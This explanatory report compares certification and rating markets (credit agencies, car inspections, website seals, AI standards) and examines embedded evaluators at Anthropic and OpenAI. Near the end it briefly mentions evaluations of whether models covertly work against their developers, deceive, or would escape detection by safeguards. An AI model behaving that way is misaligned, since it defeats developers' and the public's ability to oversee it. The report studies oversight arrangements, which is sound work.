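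A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman on a letter asking ASME whether a delay was acceptable. The chairman drafted ASME's reply, which suggested that a device with a delay could be dangerous, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law because the two officials had acted with its apparent authority, even though ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

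Opponents of a product can also win a vote by bringing in new voters. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the electrical code used across the United States, voted on whether to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing and their allies had recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and the proposal lost 394 to 390. The steel makers later argued that their campaign was exempt from antitrust law as a form of lobbying, because many governments adopt the code as law. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

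The court also noted that UL and similar laboratories would not normally list a product that failed to meet the code. A manufacturer can take its product elsewhere if one laboratory treats it unfairly, but an unfair rule affects its results at every laboratory. Competition between certifiers therefore does not correct a biased standard, and users need protection when the standard is written, such as limits on how many votes one industry can hold.

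Similar concerns have arisen about AI in Europe, where private standards bodies write the technical rules that support the law. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman (2026) that the European Commission had not done enough to make this process transparent and inclusive. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission representatives attend the meetings but do not draft the standards, and the Commission reviews each standard before giving it legal effect. This review could catch requirements that conflict with the law but might miss lawful ones that suit the largest companies.

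### The competing AI rulebooks

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, has the clearest division between writing a standard and checking compliance with it. Many certifiers use the same text, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Microsoft had all obtained certificates by mid-2025. American, Dutch and British accreditors have approved BSI, the British Standards Institution, to issue them. In July 2025 the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers, including the competence of their auditors. This should make it harder for a company to find a lenient certifier.

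The certificate covers only a company's procedures, so it can't replace tests of the product. Similarly, when OSHA recognised the laboratory MET, it did not let MET replace factory inspections with certificates under ISO 9000, an older family of quality management standards.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a European standard that the Commission has accepted for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. This gives European standards an advantage that no voluntary standard can offer.

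The standards for the EU AI Act are late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, EN 18286, covers a company's quality management system and gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The others were still in development.

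Lawmakers responded by postponing the duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted the start date to depend on when standards became available, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Companies could therefore face the duties before the standards are ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same law requires the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that a manufacturer can follow one set.

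Checking also depends on notified bodies, private organisations that a national authority designates to assess products under EU law. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced that it was the first to gain accreditation for biometric AI systems, which include facial recognition. BSI obtained temporary accreditation for the same work from the same Dutch accreditor in March (BSI, 2026). These firms also need designation before they can act as notified bodies.

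Team-NB, which represents the notified bodies that assess medical devices, warns in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that their designation might not begin until early 2027. Its members would gain from a quicker process, but the timetable is tight because authorities would have less than two years to designate them, and they would then have to assess the devices before the rules apply.

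Even when the certification system is complete, most companies with stand-alone high-risk AI systems will assess themselves. The AI Act requires a notified body mainly for certain biometric systems, and their makers can usually avoid using one if they fully apply harmonised standards. A finished European standard could therefore reduce the demand for certifiers. By contrast, OSHA requires a recognised laboratory to approve electrical products even though the standards for them are well established.

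AIUC-1, the insurance-linked standard for AI agents, has more in common with UL's early years. It covers security, reliability and the handling of private data, among other things. AIUC writes the standard, approves the audit firms that check companies against it, and has a business interest in the insurance, which gives it more control than the insurers who supported UL had. One of those firms, Schellman, also issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a certifier doesn't have to use only one standard.

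The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and publishes guidance on how to test them. In February 2026 it launched an initiative to encourage industry-led standards for AI agents. It doesn't certify products, and companies are free to ignore its guidance.

| Rulebook | Who writes it | Who checks a company | What a company gains |
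|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | Accredited certifiers | A certificate to show customers |
| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC | Usually the company itself, sometimes a notified body | A legal presumption that it meets the AI Act's rules on managing quality |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Audit firms that AIUC approves | A certificate that may help it obtain insurance |
| CAISI guidance | The US government, with industry | No certifier | Advice on testing |

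### Few laws require an outside check

Demand for electrical certification grew because insurers, building inspectors and eventually OSHA insisted on it. Few governments have done the same for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that regulate AI but have no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan and Brazil. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI in the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions.

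Ninety of these provisions provide for self-assessment, and 30 allow an independent third party. Some allow either and are counted in both groups. Only six provisions are in binding law, and two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the company that built the model to evaluate it. The EU provision requires developers of the most powerful models to carry out adversarial testing, but not to hire an outsider to do it.

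The totals count provisions, so governments that publish a lot of guidance heavily influence them. Australia accounts for 25 of the 136, and more than half of those come from New South Wales. The study also leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Some American states have moved towards licensing independent verification organisations, which would create a new source of demand.

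When governments call for outside checks, they usually borrow the method from another field. The Dubai International Financial Centre has the most explicit system of third-party certification in the study, which relies on a data protection regulator's existing power to accredit certifiers. Draft bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. This helps new certifiers get started, but each country may approve them under different rules.

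Schwab and colleagues found that governments mostly name a kind of test without saying what result counts as a pass. Safety testing was the most common kind, with 21 provisions, and the great majority set no threshold. Two certifiers could follow such a rule faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The sponsors Lerner and Tirole describe would consider that difference when choosing a certifier.

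### One standard, one per region or none

Rules for managing AI inside companies are the closest thing to a common standard. ISO/IEC 42001 has certifiers and accreditors in several countries, and a buyer anywhere can ask for it. But it won't replace EN 18286 in Europe, where only the European standard carries the legal presumption of conformity. A company that sells in Europe and elsewhere will probably use both standards and reuse much of the paperwork.

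The cost of following several rulebooks will affect how long separate regional standards last. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that companies can easily meet different rules in different places because the expensive part, the trained model, stays the same and only the documents change, which would allow regional standards to persist. The paper also cites the opposite view, that Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models concerns the model itself and that changing a model for each market is too expensive, so companies that sign the code would follow it everywhere.

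The first argument fits EN 18286 better, since that standard deals with a company's procedures and records. High-risk systems are therefore more likely to have one standard per region, with ISO/IEC 42001 alongside as the international certificate for procurement. AIUC-1 could become the common standard for insuring AI agents if enough insurers ask for it, but its backers would have to persuade them without the support of a law.

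Certifiers have not converged on a standard for dangerous abilities in frontier models. By October 2026 the European Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It directs developers to the code of practice, which doesn't give them the legal presumption that harmonised standards would. Evaluators have begun to agree on how they should work, for example through AEF-1, a standard on their independence, but not on what results a model must achieve to pass.

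## Does competition between raters make ratings better or worse?

A company that can choose its certifier can hire several, compare the results and publish only the best. Credit analysts call this ratings shopping. It inflates published ratings even if every rater is honest, and adding raters increases the inflation. But competing raters can also expose each other's mistakes, and studies of older markets have found both effects.

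### How honest raters produce inflated ratings

Suppose a bond deserves a rating of BBB, and each rater is equally likely to rate it correctly, one step (or "notch") too high at BBB+, or one notch too low at BBB−. A seller who asks one rater and publishes the result, whatever it is, will get an accurate rating on average.

Now the seller asks three raters and publishes the highest rating. It will be a notch too high unless none of the three rates too high, which happens (2/3)³ = 8 times in 27. The published rating is therefore too high 19 times in 27, right 7 times, and too low once, when all three raters err downwards. On average it is (19 − 1)/27, or two-thirds of a notch, too high, even though nobody has lied.

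| Raters asked | Average inflation if errors are one notch | Average inflation if errors are three notches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 2.59 |

Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) models issuers who can hide unfavorable ratings. Raters largely agree about simple assets, so an issuer gains little by hiding a rating, but they disagree more about complex ones, such as bundles of thousands of mortgages. This could explain why ratings became inflated only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s.

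Buyers could correct for shopping if they knew how many raters the seller had asked. In the example, they would subtract two-thirds of a notch. But they usually don't know. Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, said in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market couldn't tell which agencies had looked at a deal without being hired.

### When one rater serves buyers better than two

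A second rater also gives buyers more information, which might outweigh the harm from ratings shopping. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) compares the two effects. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each rater receives a signal that is usually right. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay to publish it.

Suppose the signal is right 80% of the time and the raters report it honestly. With one rater, 20% of bad investments get a good rating. With two, 36% get at least one. Careful investors still benefit from the second rater, because two good ratings make them 94% sure that the investment is good, up from 80% with a single rater. If they see only one good rating, they infer that the other was bad and go back to 50%.

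Other investors, perhaps pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investment turns out, take ratings at face value. When they see a single good rating, they still believe the investment is 80% likely to be good, and they overpay. Bolton and colleagues found that for a broad range of assumptions this harm is larger than the benefit of the extra information, so one rater is more efficient than two. When they extended the model to two periods, so that a rater's reputation depended on its record, one rater was better in every case.

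Raters in the model can also lie. Suppose a rater earns $1 million if the issuer publishes a good rating, and loses $20 million of future business if the investment defaults. If bad investments default 10% of the time, a false rating costs the rater $2 million on average, so it stays honest. If only 4% default during a boom, the expected cost falls to $800,000 and lying is profitable. Raters also have more reason to lie for large clients. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals examined by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 12 firms arranged 80% of the business.

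*Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) also found that competing raters inflate ratings more than a monopolist does, in a model where raters weigh fees against reputation. A laboratory experiment by Rabanal and Rud, cited in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021), pointed the other way. Competition lowered the fees that raters could charge, so they had less to gain from inflating, and fewer buyers were naive. The theoretical case against competition therefore depends on fees staying high and many buyers continuing to trust ratings without question.

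### Does it matter if sellers can use several certifiers?

A certifier that earns a fee from every applicant doesn't want to be too accurate. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) shows that such a certifier must be accurate enough to attract good sellers but lax enough to keep bad ones applying.

Suppose half of all products are good and worth 1 to buyers, the rest are worthless, and a certificate costs 0.1. Good products always pass. If the certifier catches 70% of bad products, 50 good ones pass for every 15 bad ones, so buyers pay about 0.77 for a certified product. The seller of a bad product has a 30% chance of getting that price. That chance is worth about 0.23, more than the certificate costs, so the seller applies. If the certifier caught 95%, the chance would be worth less than 0.05, so sellers of bad products would stay away and the certifier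 would lose half its customers.

If each seller can use only one certifier, competition corrects lenient ratings. Good sellers move to the more accurate certifier, where their products fetch a higher price. Only bad products then carry the lenient certifier's mark, so it becomes worthless.

If sellers can hold both certificates, the effect reverses. Suppose two certifiers each catch 70% of bad products and make independent mistakes. A bad product then has only a 9% chance of passing both, which is not worth two fees, so bad sellers stop applying. To get them back, both certifiers would have to lower their catch rates to about 45%, which would let roughly 30% of bad products pass both tests.

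Multi-homing protects AI developers from being locked into a bad benchmark, but here it weakens the pressure on certifiers to be accurate. This result assumes that certifiers want bad sellers' business, which is reasonable for a firm paid per certificate but not for a charity that exists to find dangerous models.

### How three agencies came to dominate credit rating

Investors originally paid for credit ratings. John Moody began selling ratings of railway bonds in printed manuals in 1909. In the early 1970s the agencies started charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. Lawrence White's *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) gives several possible reasons. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. The bankruptcy of the railway company Penn Central in 1970 had frightened investors, which made issuers more willing to pay for ratings to reassure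 them.

By then, regulators had made ratings hard to do without. According to Carrier Management (2013), American banks had been unable to hold bonds below "investment grade" since 1936. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings in its own rules and accepted only those of Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. A few other firms later gained the same status, but mergers brought the number back to three, and the SEC admitted no more until 2003. Bolton and colleagues quote White's description of the status as an "absolute barrier to entry". Moody's had an operating margin above 50% for six consecutive years before the crisis.

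Congress tried to open the market with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, declaring that "additional competition is in the public interest" (quoted by the economist Jacopo Bizzotto). The act let agencies register with the SEC if they met set requirements, and ten had done so by the end of 2024.

The three largest agencies issued 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023, according to the SEC (2025). They also took 91.9% of the revenue. The table shows how the ratings were divided at the end of 2023.

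| Type of rating | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Largest other agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government debt | 55.2% | 33.5% | 10.2% | KBRA, 0.6% |
| Companies | 43.5% | 26.1% | 16.8% | Egan-Jones, 6.7% |
| Financial institutions | 39.3% | 25.4% | 24.0% | DBRS, 5.9% |
| Asset-backed securities | 20.2% | 27.5% | 19.5% | DBRS, 22.9% |
| Insurers | 31.6% | 12.3% | 14.7% | A.M. Best, 33.4% |
| All | 50.0% | 31.7% | 12.5% | DBRS, 3.0% |

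The concentration index based on raters' shares of all credit ratings is about 3,670, twice the level at which US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated. The index falls to about 2,300 without government debt, which accounts for more than three-quarters of all ratings.

Smaller agencies have done best on deals that normally carry several ratings. In 2023, KBRA rated 63.4% by value of the commercial-mortgage securities issued without government backing, more than Moody's or S&P. A newcomer can win this work without displacing another agency, but these securities are also complex, which gives issuers the strongest incentive to shop for favorable ratings.

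Users' own rules keep newcomers out too. CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, accepts ratings only from the big three in several of its investment programmes, according to the newsletter Open Banker. An investor that follows such a rule can't reward a better rating from a smaller agency.

Small rating agencies can still find it hard to expand. Egan-Jones, founded in 1995, lost its right to rate government and asset-backed debt more than a decade ago and has applied to get it back. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reports that the SEC doubted whether the firm had enough money and managers to produce ratings with integrity. Those doubts may be sensible for a weak applicant, but established agencies rarely have to answer them.

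The SEC also forbids an agency to rate a client that provides 10% or more of its revenue. It refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits*, 2026). The rule protects independence but affects small agencies much more than large ones. Moody's earned $2.9 billion from ratings in 2023 and could take almost $290 million from one client. An agency with revenue of $20 million would have to take less than $2 million.

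### What happened when Fitch grew

Fitch was much smaller than S&P and Moody's before it began expanding in the late 1990s, and its market share grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to study how the two larger agencies responded to more competition.

Ratings from S&P and Moody's went up as Fitch gained market share. The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in Fitch's share (a typical difference between industries and years) raised S&P's average rating by 0.19 notches, which is like moving about one company in five up a notch. The ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting which companies would default. The higher ratings might only mean that companies had become safer, but the other two changes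 are harder to explain that way.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, challenged the finding. Fitch might have had a large share in industries whose companies had high ratings for other reasons. Utilities, for example, have regulated prices and fairly steady income, so a study that compared them with retailers could link Fitch to high ratings even if Fitch had no influence on ratings. When Bae and colleagues controlled for unobserved differences between industries and left out regulated firms, the link disappeared.

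Bae, with different co-authors, later found a similar problem in Canada, where S&P was the challenger. The local agency, DBRS, responded to S&P's rapid growth with more generous and less informative ratings. Other studies in Vu and colleagues' review found that S&P and Moody's inflated ratings of mortgage-backed and similar securities when Fitch threatened their business, though the effect faded with time. The case against competition is therefore stronger for complex securities than for ordinary American corporate bonds.

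Vu and colleagues studied the ratings of 132 governments from 2000 to 2016. When Fitch's regional market share rose by one standard deviation, Moody's ratings were 1.6 notches higher and S&P's were one notch higher. These effects are suspiciously large compared with the 0.19 notches for companies, and Fitch may have expanded where governments' finances were improving. But the link was stronger for governments that paid for their ratings, as we would expect if the agencies were trying to please clients.

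DBRS's growth had the opposite effect, making S&P, Moody's and Fitch stricter, even though DBRS's own ratings averaged 0.3 notches higher than theirs. Vu and colleagues suggest that the larger agencies were protecting their reputations and trying to make the newcomer look less credible.

### Entrants that were stricter or had different customers

S&P entered the market for insurers' ratings in the late 1980s, when A.M. Best had a near monopoly. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found in *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (2012) that S&P required more financial strength than A.M. Best for an equivalent rating. The insurers that bought a second rating from S&P were better than average for their A.M. Best grade.

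One explanation for why a stricter rater can enter a market is that a monopolist puts companies of quite different quality into the same grade. Suppose A.M. Best gives its top grade to every insurer scoring from 80 to 100 on some measure of strength, so customers treat each of them as a 90. An insurer scoring 98 will pay for a mark that requires at least 95. In Lizzeri's model, a rival can enter in the same way when a monopolist reveals too little. S&P used stricter standards than A.M. Best and now rates almost as many insurers, so this strategy can succeed.

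Han Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after a rival, Egan-Jones, began covering it. Investors paid Egan-Jones for its ratings at the time, so it had little reason to flatter issuers. Once Egan-Jones covered a company, S&P's ratings of it responded more to changes in credit risk, and S&P's upgrades and downgrades gave investors more information. Investors could compare Egan-Jones's ratings with S&P's, even though Egan-Jones didn't take S&P's fees.

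Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, perhaps because investors had become more interested in them, and that interest could also have made S&P more careful. The result still fits the other studies well, because Egan-Jones competed for investors' trust, whereas Fitch, which may have weakened ratings, competed for the same issuers' money.

Much of the recent growth in credit rating has been in private ratings, which can't be compared publicly because only the issuer and chosen investors can see them. Insurers increasingly buy debt with these ratings, and regulators use them to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) reports that private ratings made up 42% of the 19,443 securities filings that US insurance regulators reviewed in 2024, up from 25% a year earlier. Small and mid-sized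 agencies issue more than 80% of private ratings, and Egan-Jones is now one of the two largest suppliers.

Press coverage reprinted by ESMA (2026), the European Union's financial markets regulator, describes a study in which US insurance regulators scored some of these securities themselves. Smaller agencies had rated the securities about three notches higher than the regulators did, and larger agencies about two notches higher. The one-notch difference doesn't prove that smaller agencies are more lenient, because they may rate different kinds of deals. Outsiders can't see the ratings, so they can't settle the question.

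### Car inspections and website seals

In credit rating, a default eventually shows that a rater was wrong. Owners of cars with faulty exhausts never get such a signal and have little reason to want one, since the pollution harms other people. New York State requires emissions tests, which private garages carry out at a capped price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer after failing a car. New garages also used leniency to win business.

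Customers reward leniency in California as well. Thomas Hubbard's *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002) found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Garages have little besides leniency to compete on, because the price is limited and a stricter garage can't offer a more valuable certificate, the way S&P could to strong insurers.

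Website seals are closer to voluntary certification of AI companies. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman checked certified sites against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for spam, spyware and other dangers. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe's sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of other sites. Untrustworthy sites gained most from the seal, and TRUSTe did little to stop them getting it.

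BBBOnLine had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that its seal was a modest sign of quality. But TRUSTe was better known, so competition from a stricter rival was not enough to make it careful. Most visitors did not know that the two seals meant different things. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping annual checks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

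### Where competition would help in AI

Competition has worked best where users pay for ratings or can check them, and where a strict rating is worth more to good sellers than a lenient one. Public scores for AI models meet some of these conditions. Customers who use a model for coding every day will soon notice if a leaderboard has overrated it. Evaluators can also test any public model without the developer's permission, so a developer can't suppress a poor result from Artificial Analysis or Epoch AI by refusing to pay for it. By contrast, credit ratings that the issuer hasn't requested are so rare that Bolton and colleagues left them out of their model.

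Developers can still shop among scores when they advertise a model. If two models are equally good and luck decides which does better on each of 20 benchmarks, each will win about ten, and both developers can truthfully advertise their wins. Shopping could help explain why Baack and colleagues found so little overlap between the benchmarks that developers highlighted. Developers also have innocent reasons to choose different tests, such as serving different customers. Readers can avoid the problem by using an index that scores every model on the same tests.

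Harder benchmarks are the nearest equivalent to S&P's stricter insurance ratings. A developer with a strong model gains from a test that separates that model from weaker ones, so benchmark makers can attract developers by being strict. This may be partly why developers adopted DeepSWE so quickly.

Safety assessments look more like car inspections. The developer chooses the evaluator and has a large say in what becomes public, and the harm from a wrong result falls mostly on other people. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. A developer that asks three independent evaluators has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean report. If it can keep the other reports private, readers will not know that it asked three.

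I know of no evidence that developers do this.

Few laws require a clean report, so a developer with a bad one can usually say less about its tests. There are also few evaluators to choose from, and many of their staff took the job because they worry about AI risks. Developers would be more tempted to look for a lenient evaluator if a law required them to pass an assessment but let them choose who carried it out, as New York does with car inspections.

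A specialist evaluator would also struggle to meet a rule like the SEC's 10% limit. If its only clients were six developers paying equal amounts, each would provide almost 17% of its revenue. It would need at least 11 clients paying equal amounts to comply, more than the number of companies that build frontier models in the United States.

Insurers that cover AI agents could play the same role for certifiers that investors played for Egan-Jones, by dropping lenient ones. This should work for common failures, such as an agent that leaks customers' data, because insurers would soon learn from claims which certificates were reliable. It would work much less well for rare disasters, because an insurer might go decades without a claim that revealed a careless certifier.

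## How much control do AI developers have over the evaluators that rate them?

An evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients. If three developers pay it equal fees, losing one costs it a third of its income, whereas a garage with a thousand customers loses 0.1% when a dissatisfied customer leaves.

Losing a client reduces an evaluator's profit by a larger percentage than its revenue, because the evaluator can't cut staff immediately. Suppose three developers each pay $10 million a year and the evaluator's costs are $27 million a year, leaving a profit of $3 million. If one developer leaves, the evaluator loses $7 million a year until it cuts staff. If the same $30 million came from a thousand clients paying equal amounts, losing one would reduce the profit only to $2.97 million.

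A developer risks much less than its evaluator does if the two fall out. Developers already carry out about two-thirds of the evaluations in their own system cards, so a developer can do the work itself or hire someone else, but an evaluator can get an unreleased model only from the company that built it. The imbalance exists even when the evaluator charges nothing, and it would remain if there were only one evaluator, unless customers or regulators insisted on seeing that evaluator's report.

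### Accenture inside Anthropic

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies called for embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first, in a non-exclusive arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in capacity for this work over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack models to find their weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards.

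Anthropic's share is at least $200 million a year, more than twice the annual budget of the UK AI Security Institute. But if all of it went to Accenture, it would make up only about 0.3% of the firm's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. In terms of dependence on fees, Accenture is about as independent as an evaluator of frontier models can be.

Anthropic and Accenture do a lot of other business together, however. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent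 evaluator*).

Accenture's consultants help clients build systems on Claude, and a damning report by their colleagues would make those projects harder to sell. Accenture would have this conflict even if it evaluated Claude for free. As a large customer, Accenture has some leverage over Anthropic, but both companies gain if the public thinks Claude is safe. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

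Anthropic has chosen its evaluator and agreed to pay it directly. Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. Anthropic concedes that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. METR and Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI before. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models as they produce answers.

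| Evaluator | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including versions saved during training, with training data, monitoring records and talks with researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, with samples of its training, tests and monitoring records |
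| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and debug training | Access to the models' internals |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, a big commitment for such a small organisation. Transluce's project lasts six weeks from early December.

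Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

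OpenAI and Transluce also plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with deeper access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the second. It has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even though no fee is involved.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, so a serious problem in an internal model should reach people who can act on it, but customers, governments and rival developers might never hear of it.

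Apollo's agreement similarly lets OpenAI ask it to remove confidential evidence, but OpenAI can't object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, such as logs, before publishing this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say that OpenAI had refused and explain how this limited its conclusions.

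Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements fall short of the pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

By early December, OpenAI and Apollo Research were publicly disputing what they had agreed. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described an examination of training, evaluations and internal use. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called his statement a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety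 Audit*, 2026).

OpenAI's original announcement promised access to "selected" models and records for a first stage, so each side can cite wording that supports its position. The dispute shows why Apollo had insisted on the right to publicly explain the limits of its work. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, readers might have seen only a final report that covered less than they expected.

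### What the evaluators asked for

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. More than 100 people have signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations that might do such evaluations. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions, which the table compares with two of the arrangements.

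| Condition in the letter | Transluce at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and have no other significant business with the developer | Transluce takes no fee for the pilot | Accenture is a major customer and commercial partner |
| Developers use several evaluators with different expertise | OpenAI chose four | Accenture is the first, and Anthropic can add others |
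| Evaluators publish their methods and findings, with limited redactions | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | The parties have no established reporting standard |
| Developers can't retaliate, and funding continues after a bad report | Transluce can take disputes to the board's safety committee, but the next phase is not final | Anthropic pays directly, though the money matters little to Accenture |
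| Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees | Transluce says its access falls short of this | Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's |

OpenAI has given limited access to an evaluator with few commercial ties to it, while Anthropic has promised broad access to one of its main business partners. The letter asks for broad access and independence. Developers have little reason to offer both voluntarily, because an independent evaluator with full access is the most likely to publish damaging findings.

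The Forum's members would gain work if developers accepted these conditions, and the rule against other significant business would exclude many large consulting firms that compete with them. The rule is still reasonable, and American auditors already face a similar restriction.

### When a developer owns part of its supplier

Scale AI supplied human-labelled training data to most of the leading AI developers and also published benchmarks. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. Within days Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, which cut 14% of its staff in July.

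Customers left the data supplier because their orders for training data could reveal their plans to a competitor. An embedded evaluator knows far more than a data supplier, including the weaknesses of unreleased models, so a rival's stake in an evaluator should drive clients away just as quickly. A developer that owns part of the evaluator testing its own models doesn't face this pressure, because its secrets are safe. The people who should worry are the readers of the evaluator's report, who usually don't pay for it.

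Developers kept using Scale's benchmarks. In February 2026, less than a year after winding down its other work with Scale, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale had built. Anyone can run the public part of that test without sending Scale information, so Meta's stake in Scale gave Meta much less influence over developers that used the benchmark than over developers that bought Scale's data.

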